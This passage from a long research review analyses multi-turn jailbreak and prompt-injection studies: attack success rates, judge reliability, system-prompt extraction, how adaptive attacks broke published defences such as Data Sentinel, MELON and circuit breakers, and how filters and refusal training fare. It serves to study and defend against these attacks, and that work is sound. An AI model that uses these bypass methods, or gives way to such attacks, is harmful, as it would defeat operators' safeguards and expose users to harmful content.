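| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

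Chain of Attack has the highest success rate under its own conditions, but that rate falls from 81.1% to 45.9% with the tight budget, and to 11.3% when all the judges must also agree. Crescendo has the lowest rate under its own conditions, at 24.1%, but changes much less. Its rate is 24.8% with the tight budget and 18.3% when all the judges must also agree, which is the second highest under those strictest conditions. On the three older models in the study, all from 2024, Crescendo has the highest rate under the strictest conditions, with 67.3% on GPT-4o.

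ActorBreaker's original score depended mostly on extra tries, since the tight budget lowered it by 20 points and the stricter judging by only 9. For the foot-in-the-door attack, the budget lowered the score by less than 6 points and the stricter judging by 59. This sensitivity to judging may help explain why Feng and colleagues, who used a different judge, measured a much lower success rate for that attack than its inventors had.

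Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o was 5 points, or eight tasks, higher under the tight budget, even though a smaller budget shouldn't make an attack stronger. The increase presumably comes from chance or some difference in settings, so differences of this size between other attacks also deserve caution.

Requiring three judges to agree may also understate how well some attacks work. An attack can stop once its own judge decides it has succeeded, so an attack with a lenient judge may stop at a reply that a strict judge would reject, even with messages left to try for a better one. Chain of Attack and the foot-in-the-door attack might have scored higher if a stricter judge had decided when they could stop.

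Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when they replaced its method of writing messages with another attack's. Changing its rules for rewording and restarting had smaller effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which did best on GPT-5 under the strictest conditions, are the only two of the five attacks that write each message after reading the previous reply. This suggests that an attacker gains something from the conversation besides more tries, although the attacks differ in other ways.

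Another experiment tested whether repeated runs need new strategies. Crescendo followed the same general strategy in every run, with only randomness making the messages differ, while X-Teaming used a new strategy each time. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming climbed more slowly to about the same level. Repeating one strategy can therefore work about as well as trying many, at least when the messages are good.

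How an attacker uses a fixed budget also matters. An attack that combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and restarting beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. On several, including Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast, it outscored Crescendo by more than 20 points. Only the judge with the five-point scale scored this test, so the absolute rates might be lower if all three judges had to agree.

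### How judges affect the count

In tests by Song and colleagues, two judges gave very different success rates for the same attacks. On a small version of DeepSeek-R1, Llama Guard labeled 83.3% of the *MultiBreak* attacks as successful on the first try, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 26.6% as successful. Within ten tries, the figures were 96.8% and 77.9%.

People then rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings suggest that a judge's reliability can depend heavily on the target model. For the DeepSeek model, the GPT judge agreed with people only 13.4% of the time, and every disagreement was over a harmful reply that it had rated harmless. Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2% of the time, but it wrongly classed 60% of the harmless replies as harmful. For GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time and Llama Guard 79.2%.

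A judge's false alarms matter more when the attacker has many tries. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as harmful. If those errors are independent, ten tries will produce at least one apparent success on about 40% of tasks. Real errors probably cluster on particular tasks, which would lower the figure. But a study that counts a task as successful if any of ten tries succeeds still needs a more accurate judge than one that reports the average run. For this reason, Russinovich and colleagues were wise to check their best results by hand.

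### Cisco's paired tests

The largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the models.

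| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
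| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Cisco sells AI security products, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company designed the findings to inform one of them, AI Defense. Conley and Chang argue that protection has to move outside the model, which is where such products work. Their tests left out the system prompts and content filters of finished products, so the rates describe the models alone, not the apps the public uses.

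Conley and Chang conclude that a model's resistance to single messages does not reliably predict its resistance to conversations. Their results support this as practical advice for choosing a model, but do not show how much conversation adds to an attack, because the single-turn and multi-turn tests used different material. The single-turn prompts used methods such as impersonating another AI, while the multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation.

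Attack success rates on Amazon's three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower in multi-turn tests than in single-turn tests. Extra turns can't by themselves leave an attacker worse off, because the attacker could always send the single-turn prompt as the first message. The drops must therefore come at least partly from the choice of prompts and strategies. That choice can presumably raise success rates too, so Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise doesn't measure how much conversation itself helps.

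Repeated tries also complicate the multi-turn rates, which are measured per attack. Cisco's conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, and an attacker who needs only one success would care more about the rate per conversation. At 11.16% per attack, Claude Opus 4.5 would fail at least once in about 43% of conversations if the attacks were independent, but in closer to 11% if the successes clustered in the same few conversations.

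Comparisons between models are sounder because all of them faced the same kinds of attack. With reasoning enabled, the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower for multi-turn attacks and about 10 points lower for single-turn attacks. The model mattered far more than the attacker's strategy. Average success rates across all 15 models ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, but within every strategy the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 points apart.

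In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. According to the headline, attack success rates "hit 88%", the same figure as before.

The 88% figure is probably the 88.30% from the May tests. If so, it is the rate for Grok with reasoning turned off, across all the subjects in the multi-turn test. It is unlikely to be one model's rate on one subject, because Cisco mostly tried five attacks per model on each subject, which can only give multiples of 20%. The similar numbers don't prove that the data is the same, and Cisco may have run other tests on biological weapons. But it would be a mistake to read 88% as the chance that ChatGPT or Claude will help with a biological weapon.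 In the May tests, the multi-turn rates for the GPT and Claude models were between 11% and 25% across all subjects.

### Whether an attack still needs its earlier turns

Some studies do report a gain from extra turns. Conley and Chang cite a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues, which found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and found that the multi-turn advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks did worst, moving to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

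That largest gain is probably an overestimate. Song and colleagues used one program to write the single-turn attacks and others to write the multi-turn ones, so the quality of the writing may explain some of the difference. They had also selected the multi-turn attacks for success against a group of test models. If researchers pick the categories with the lowest single-turn scores, some of those scores will be low by chance, so almost any second test will look like an improvement.

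An experiment from October 2026 asks instead what happens when an attacker removes the early turns of a successful attack. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took the last few messages of each attack, sent them unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. They call the shortest sequence that still works the effective horizon:

H = min{k : ṽ_k ≥ v − ε}

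Here v is the judge's score for the original attack, ṽ_k is the score when the attacker sends only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in the score that still counts as recovering the result. Suppose someone takes five messages to persuade a recipe assistant to write a sonnet. If the last two messages also produce a sonnet in a new conversation, but the last one alone does not, then H is 2 and the attacker needed only 40% of the messages.

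Wei and colleagues applied this test to successful attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, which uses a trained attacking model. Two-message attacks needed an average of 73% of their messages for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. Since a two-message attack needs either one message or both, the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of X-Teaming's cases and 64% of TROJail's. Longer attacks needed 50% to 60% of their messages on average. In a larger test with 1,500 tasks, 111 five-message attacks by X-Teaming succeeded, and they needed an average of 51% of their messages, or two to three of the five.

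Much of a long conversation may therefore go toward finding the right messages rather than preparing the model to accept them. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker might never have thought of the later messages without the earlier ones. But once someone has found a sequence that works, another person may be able to reuse a shorter version. Limits on accounts and queries would then hinder the person searching for a sequence more than someone who copies it.

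Training can also lead an attacker directly to short messages. In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), which tested attacks on AI agents that use tools, the attacking model tended towards brief, instruction-like messages and away from persuasion over several turns.

One weakness of the effective horizon measure is that finding the shortest sequence takes repeated tries. A five-message attack can be replayed up to five times, and one lucky reply to a short sequence is enough to make the earlier messages look unnecessary. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the replays could give more robust estimates. The average effective horizon for longer attacks is also more than one message, so the results don't show that a typical multi-turn attack is a single-turn attack with padding.

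The study also tested whether a failed conversation is worth continuing. X-Teaming had five turns at each of 159 tasks, and five more if it failed. One version continued from the whole failed conversation. Another went back to the most promising point and kept only the messages needed to reach it again. The study did not report results for abandoning the conversation and starting again with five new turns. The third column gives an upper limit for that approach, calculated with the formula for repeated tries.

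| Target | After five turns | Limit for a fresh second attempt | Five more turns, whole history | Five more turns, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 25.7% | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 71.4% | 54.7% | 63.5% |

On all three models, continuing the whole conversation gave a lower rate than the upper limit for starting again. A second attempt might therefore have gained as much as the five extra turns did, so their gain of 8 to 10 points isn't evidence that a longer conversation helps. The comparison doesn't prove that a fresh start would be better either, because unequal difficulty would keep the rate for a fresh start below the limit.

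The shortened history did better than the whole history on every model, and on GPT-5.6 Luna it clearly exceeded the limit of what one fresh start could be expected to achieve. On that model, the attacker therefore seems to have gained something by keeping the useful part of the conversation. But finding the shortened history took extra replays, which are not counted in the five additional turns. A fair test would give the same number of messages to an attacker who starts again.

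## Whether hiding the system prompt and the safeguards protects a model

Repeated tries give an attacker more chances to succeed, and each refusal also hints at what the system prompt forbids or what a safeguard classifier flags. An operator may hope to slow attackers down by keeping the system prompt and the safeguards secret. How much this helps depends on whether attacks need the hidden information and how easily attackers can get it.

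### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second is that a cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It means that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can easily replace.

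Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they argue that researchers should test defences for language models against attackers who know the design. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Attackers will eventually learn how a widely used defence works, by reading about it, probing it or talking to people who helped build it.
2. The operator may not notice when this happens, and can't quickly replace the design.
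3. A defence that works only while attackers are ignorant will therefore fail at a time the operator can't predict.
4. A test shows how much protection the operator can count on only if the attacker in the test knows the design.

The first two steps are very plausible for a defence described in a published paper. They are less plausible for a private system prompt, which an operator can rewrite in a few hours.

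A jailbreak defense has no obvious counterpart to a cipher's key, which separates the people who should be able to read a message from everyone else. A jailbreaker is usually another customer, and the model has to decide from the text whether to answer. A closed model's weights are secret, but they make a poor key because the developer can't easily replace them and an attacker who only converses with the model never needs them. The system prompt is also a poor key, because it is included in every conversation and the model may repeat it.

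Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, uses a secret string called a key to detect instructions hidden in a document. It asks a detector model to repeat the key while ignoring the document. If the detector fails, the document has presumably taken control of it. An attacker can evade this check without knowing the key, by writing text that misdirects the main model but still lets the detector repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues got past the defence in every case.

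Russinovich and Salem proposed signing conversation histories with a cryptographic key, but the key protects only the record of who wrote each message. It doesn't protect the model's refusals, which depend on what a message asks for.

Kerckhoffs's principle can't describe a secure language model, because a language model has no key. It is still a good rule for testing, because the protection a defence gives against an attacker who knows how it works is the protection that would remain after a leak. Operators need not publish everything, though. Governments often keep their ciphers secret, even though they may have designed them to withstand disclosure.

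### What an operator can hide

Most of the attacks described so far need none of the information an operator might hide. The table lists the main secrets, including the threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks a message.

| Possible secret | Whether published black-box attacks needed it | How an attacker might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | By questioning the model, with uncertain accuracy |
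| Chat template | Only to imitate its markers from a chat window | From the published model, or by probing |
| Classifier rules | No, though knowing them can help | From papers, published policies and the reasons given for refusals |
| Classifier threshold | No, though some automated attacks used the classifier's scores | By noting which messages get through |
| An agent's tools | Not to obtain forbidden text, but an attack that misuses a tool has to suit the tools available | From documentation, the agent's behaviour or its system prompt |

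Mia and colleagues use "white-box" both for attackers who have information about the defence and for attackers who have the model's internals. These attackers are very different, because anyone can read a paper about a classifier, while getting the weights of a closed model would take a serious theft.

An operator can realistically withhold the results a defence produces for each message, as *DoubtProbe* assumes. The design of the defence is harder to hide because the published paper explains it.

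### Recovering system prompts

Companies often treat system prompts as trade secrets, and some people have bought and sold them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, found that simple queries could reveal system prompts with high probability. They tested 11 models with prompts from three sources, and also extracted prompts from ChatGPT and Claude 3 despite their defences. Those models are now old, but the number of recovered prompts has kept growing. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) studies captured prompts as documents.

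*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that has 28 fixed ways of questioning a model and learns which work best on each target. Within 20 attempts per model, the program met the paper's standard of success on all 41 commercial models tested, 12 of them closed. The closed models took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 1.3 for models that members of the public had fine-tuned.

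That standard is weaker than it sounds because the program usually has no true prompt to compare with its result. It counts an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods produce similar text. Zheng and colleagues reason that a model probably didn't invent text it produces this consistently. But a model could also answer consistently because it learned during training how assistants usually describe themselves. The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so it is unclear how much hidden text there was to find. About a quarter of the models also named the wrong developer.

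In one case, the researchers could check the result. When they directly asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its instructions, it disclosed them and then got its subagents to disclose theirs. One subagent's text closely matched a version that other people had extracted from the software package, with a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1. This is good evidence that the method can work, but secrecy was hardly possible here because Anthropic had distributed the prompt with the software.

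Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that extraction is always so easy. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, they tried an older method on 150 system prompts, ranging from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. It did worse on longer, more structured prompts, and when the attacker could see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning or tool use. Many real agents reveal even less, since a user may see only that the agent has pressed a button.

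Li and colleagues also show that common measures can exaggerate how much an attacker has recovered. In one example, the original instruction is to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A false version telling the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of matching words, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the format scored 27. Such errors in meaning would matter to someone planning a jailbreak. For example, Zheng and colleagues mention a model that answers in more detail once the user has established an educational purpose, and an attacker can exploit such an exception only if the recovered text states it correctly.

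Telling a model to keep its prompt secret achieves little. In controlled tests on four models, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced extraction quality by 6.0%, while describing the likely attacks in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%. An operator can also screen for suspicious questions, but *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) warns that an attacker who asks over several turns can accumulate evidence that looks weak in isolation.

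For a jailbreaker, what matters is how much the recovered prompt improves the next attack. Li and colleagues call this adversarial utility:

U = ASR_with − ASR_without

Adversarial utility (U) is the attack success rate (ASR) with the recovered prompt minus the ASR without it. If an attack works 20% of the time without the prompt and 35% with it, U is 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues report that their extraction method improved adversarial utility over earlier methods by an average of 6.0% on a GPT-4o chatbot and 30.5% on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. The improvement may be larger for agents because their system prompts describe tools and procedures, which makes the prompts more useful to an attacker, or because the earlier methods recovered very little from agents. Neither figure measures how much an attacker loses by having no prompt at all.

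### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Highest reported success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% on all three |
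| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | At least 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | 2 | 95% on MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past eight defences, with success rates consistently above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

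Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. The tests used jailbreaks against only two of the 12 defences, and the best attacks on those two succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. Success rates also depended on the model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

In some tests, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. It also received scores based on the target's probabilities, which an ordinary chat user never sees. The high success rates therefore don't show how much knowing the design helped.

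The MELON defence offers a better measure of how much secrecy helps. It runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a hidden one the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent tries the same action in both runs. Against an agent based on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. With no defence, the success rate on the same model was 100%. MELON therefore stopped only 24% of attacks while its workings were secret and 5% once they were known, so most of its protection depended on secrecy.

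Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who did not know that defences might be in place. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all and the search in 69%.

Most individual attempts failed, however. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% of attempts succeeded on any of the six models tested. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. The competition had no comparison group that knew about MELON, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from secrecy. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which gave them a large advantage over most real attackers.

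Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, explaining that their attacks would be guaranteed to fail in most of the test scenarios. Such defences come much closer to what Kerckhoffs wanted, because an attacker who knows the design still can't change the plan. But they suit only some tasks, and they don't stop a jailbreaker, who is the user and so writes the request the plan is based on.

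### Preparing an attack on another model

Transfer means using an attack developed on one model against another. An attacker can practise on an open model run on their own computer, where no provider can log the failures or suspend the account, and contact the target only when the attack is ready. Hiding the target's system prompt and safeguards does little to stop this, because the attacker never tries to discover them. SEMA's attacking model, for example, was trained against only a small Llama model and then succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini.

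In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson describes jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and runs the AI testing company Gray Swan AI. He co-invented GCG in 2023, and his description fits that work. If he meant GCG, his account is evidence about the frontier systems of 2023.

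An attack can also transfer between closed models. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues wrote templates for OpenAI's developer message and then used them successfully as system prompts for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. They also note that DAN, one of the best-known jailbreaks, became less effective as it became popular, which gives attackers a reason to keep their methods secret too.

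There is good evidence that attacks transfer between models only to a limited extent. Mia and colleagues list poor transfer to strongly aligned models among the common weaknesses of black-box attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents based on 13 models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models transferred broadly, with success rates of 44% to 81%, but those that had worked on more vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

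If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a weak open model is poorly suited to preparing an attack on a well-defended closed one. The attacker would need to practise on a robust model, which may mean querying a closed service whose provider could notice. However, the competition covered only prompt injection, and SEMA shows that a small practice model is sometimes enough.

### When the attacker is not the user

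An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or file usually can't see the conversation in which an agent will read them. The attacker may not know the user's name or request, or even which model the agent runs on. One might expect secrecy to matter most here, because this attacker can't ask questions and may never find out whether the attack worked.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested how much it helps an attacker to know two of these facts, the names of the model and the user. Its standard attack is a planted message that addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user. The researchers changed the names and measured how often an agent based on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated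 the test on banking tasks, with attacks that tried to steal personal data.

| Names in the planted message | *AgentDojo* | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |

Knowing both names added only 1.9 points in the first study and 4.1 in the second. An attacker who knows neither can leave them out and lose little, so hiding the names isn't much of a defence.

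Guessing the user's name wrong roughly halved the attack's success rate in the original test but made little difference in the repeat. In the original test, a correct guess added only 0.3 points and a wrong one lost 22.6, so guessing improves the expected success rate only if the attacker is almost 99% sure of the name. In the repeat, being about 34% sure is enough. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, the attacker's goals, or chance. Neither result necessarily holds for newer models.

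These tests cover only names. Knowing which tools an agent has, or what the user is about to ask, might help an attacker much more. Participants in the 2026 competition could see the whole conversation, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of their attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Someone who planted a message without seeing the conversation would presumably have done worse, though the competition didn't test this.

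### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks take more time and more attempts. MELON did much better against an attacker who didn't know how it worked. If an operator watches for repeated failures and suspends accounts, an attacker who needs 250 attempts instead of nine could be suspended before succeeding. Secrecy also gives the operator time to change a prompt or a classifier before attackers work it out.

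Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human testers the details of every defence in the system. A company can do this and still withhold the details from the public, treating any extra protection from secrecy as temporary.

Attackers also learn less if the operator reveals less about each failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search is essentially random if it receives only a yes or no for each attempt, because it can't identify the promising ones. Their search used the target's written outputs and a second model that scored each attempt from 1 to 10. When attacking the filters, the search also used the filter's confidence score. Few honest users need that score, so an operator loses almost nothing by hiding it.

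In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested automated attackers that read the target's earlier replies and change their approach. Only 0% to 1% of first attempts succeeded, so almost all of any success came from later attempts, after the attackers had received some feedback. Having more chances to get lucky may also have helped.

Withholding the reason for a refusal also hinders honest developers. A developer whose medical app keeps triggering refusals would have to find the problem by trial and error, and the repeated attempts could look much like an attack.

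## Which defences look adequate against which attacker

Whether a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attacker in the test. In 2024, the inventors of the circuit breakers defence reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against it only 3.8% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks, which are multi-turn, succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with the same defence.

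### Why circuit breakers got two scores

Circuit breakers act on a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it reads and writes. A developer starts with harmful requests and harmful answers to them. For each answer, the developer compares the original model's representation, R, with that of the copy being trained, R_cb, and trains the copy to reduce

max(0, cos(R, R_cb))

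The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore moves the copy away from the internal states in which the original could write harmful text. If the copy starts a harmful answer anyway, it may produce gibberish. A second part of the training keeps its representations of harmless text unchanged.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose ten forbidden goals, such as writing a phishing email, and ran Crescendo 20 times on each. The attacking model had at most ten turns and ten backtracks per run, and a judge model scored the replies against written criteria. The target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with and without circuit breakers. Most of the success rates they report for single goals cannot come from 20 runs (7.1%, for example, is 1 in 14), so some runs were apparently not counted.

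The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% exaggerates the effect of conversation, because the two tests also used different goals, judges and numbers of tries. A fairer comparison is with the model without circuit breakers, where Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time. Under the same conditions, then, the defence prevented only about one success in six. The defence helped much more with some goals than others. The success rate fell only from 83.3% to 75.0% for the phishing email, but from 55.6% to 7.1% for another goal.

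The automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand and used those to study what happened inside the model. They don't report whether the judge counted too many attacks as successes or too few.

They first trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's representation of it. The training data was 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind, and the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. They then took the final, harmful answer from each Crescendo conversation and fed it back to the model unchanged after the last k turns of that conversation, increasing k each time. With only the final turn included, the classifier labelled many of the answer's tokens harmful in most of the five cases. Adding one more turn usually cut that share sharply, and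 with the full conversation included, the classifier labelled most of the answer harmless.

Circuit breakers may have done so badly because their training examples were single-turn, and the same harmful words produce a different internal state when they follow an innocent conversation. But the evidence comes from five conversations with one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may have learned a difference between the two sets of text other than harmfulness.

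Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The representations hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. They consider this impractical because the attacker has to supply the model's replies, but Cheng and colleagues had already shown that a weaker model can write them. The 3.8% figure therefore doesn't cover everything an attacker can send in one message.

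### Filters on single messages

A filter that checks each user message is easy to add because the operator doesn't have to change the model. It may be a set of hand-written rules or a small classifier. This kind of filter is suited to stopping an attacker who states the forbidden request in one message, but it has much less to detect in each message when the attacker spreads the request over a conversation.

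Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested what happens when a detector built for single messages has to deal with a dialogue. The detector, GradSafe, works out how the model's parameters would have to change to make it answer a message x with "Sure". This direction of change is a gradient. GradSafe compares it with g, the average direction for a set of known harmful requests:

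S(x) = cos(gradient for x, g)

A higher GradSafe score means the message more closely resembles a harmful request. To score a conversation, Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to every run of W consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried joining all the user messages and scoring the combined text once.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues studied jailbreaks that people wrote by hand over several turns. These attacks could get past circuit breakers, and they appear to be the source of the 70% success rate that *M2S* cites for human attackers. The models in the study are now old, but other researchers still use its 537 conversations for testing. In 156 of them the attacker obscured the request, in 146 asked directly, and in 109 hid the aim behind a series of smaller questions.

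The table shows how well GradSafe separated attacks from harmless conversations. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model, attacks and harmless conversations | One message at a time | Three at a time | All joined together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, human attacks, synthetic chats | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
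| Llama 3.1 8B, human attacks, real chats | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks, real chats | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human attacks, real chats | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked almost perfect when the harmless conversations were 183 chats that another model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. Sheta and colleagues then kept the same alarm threshold and tried 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The share of harmless conversations that set off the alarm rose from 8.7% to 90.9%. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of those alarms were correct, but they can hardly account for such a large increase.

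Even the best setting would be hard to use. GradSafe caught 51% of the human attacks when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the real conversations. If a service handled a million conversations, 1,000 of them attacks, the filter would catch about 510 attacks and block nearly 100,000 harmless conversations at those rates. Only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

Crescendo was even harder to detect. Its score of 0.31 means that the attacks usually looked more innocent than ordinary chat. A Crescendo attacker writes calm, formal questions, while real users are sometimes angry or ask about sensitive subjects. Llama Guard 3 did even worse on the same attacks, but it could read only the user's messages, so its result reflects the missing replies more than the quality of Llama Guard itself.

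With Llama, GradSafe got worse when it was given more of the conversation. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. More input doesn't always hurt detection, since the longest input gave the best result with Qwen. The Llama result also doesn't show that reading more context is useless, because the extra context included only the user's messages, without the replies in which Crescendo's harmful material appears.

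### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it still applies when an attacker has found a way around the filters. It adds almost no computation to each reply. As Xu and colleagues point out, though, a developer has to repeat the training for every model. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Training works well against attacks that developers have seen many times. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested several single-turn attacks on 100 forbidden tasks, with a fixed number of tries per task. Three well-known prompts that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, including DAN, never worked on GPT-4o and worked on at most one task on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with no jailbreak worked on seven tasks on GPT-4o and five on Claude Sonnet 4. Both models, which date from before the second half of 2025, had apparently learned to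 treat the persona as a warning sign.

With up to 36 tries, an attack that disguised the request inside another kind of task succeeded on 98 tasks on GPT-4o and 60 on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests with the same number of tries succeeded on 8 and 6 respectively. Training had evidently taught these models to refuse familiar prompts, but not to recognise the same request reliably in another form.

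Models seem to have become better at refusing over several turns. In the October 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, five turns of X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of tasks against Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, but on 15.1% against Muse-Glimmer-30B, about the same as against GPT-5.6 Luna. ActorBreaker succeeded on 32.7% against the Llama model and 8.2% against GPT-5.6 Luna. But recent models vary. X-Teaming succeeded about three times as often against Gemini 3.8 Flash as against GPT-5.6 Luna, and Cisco's tests found similarly wide differences. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model resists multi-turn attacks because another model of the same age does.

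### Filters on the model's output

An output filter doesn't need to recognise the attack, because the harmful material has to appear in the reply whether the attacker used a long conversation, a fabricated history or a prefill. This makes it the most natural defence against Crescendo, where the attacker's messages look innocent while the replies become steadily more harmful.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an output filter that works while the model is still writing. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. It stops the reply at the first token t for which

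p(harmful | y_1, …, y_t) > τ

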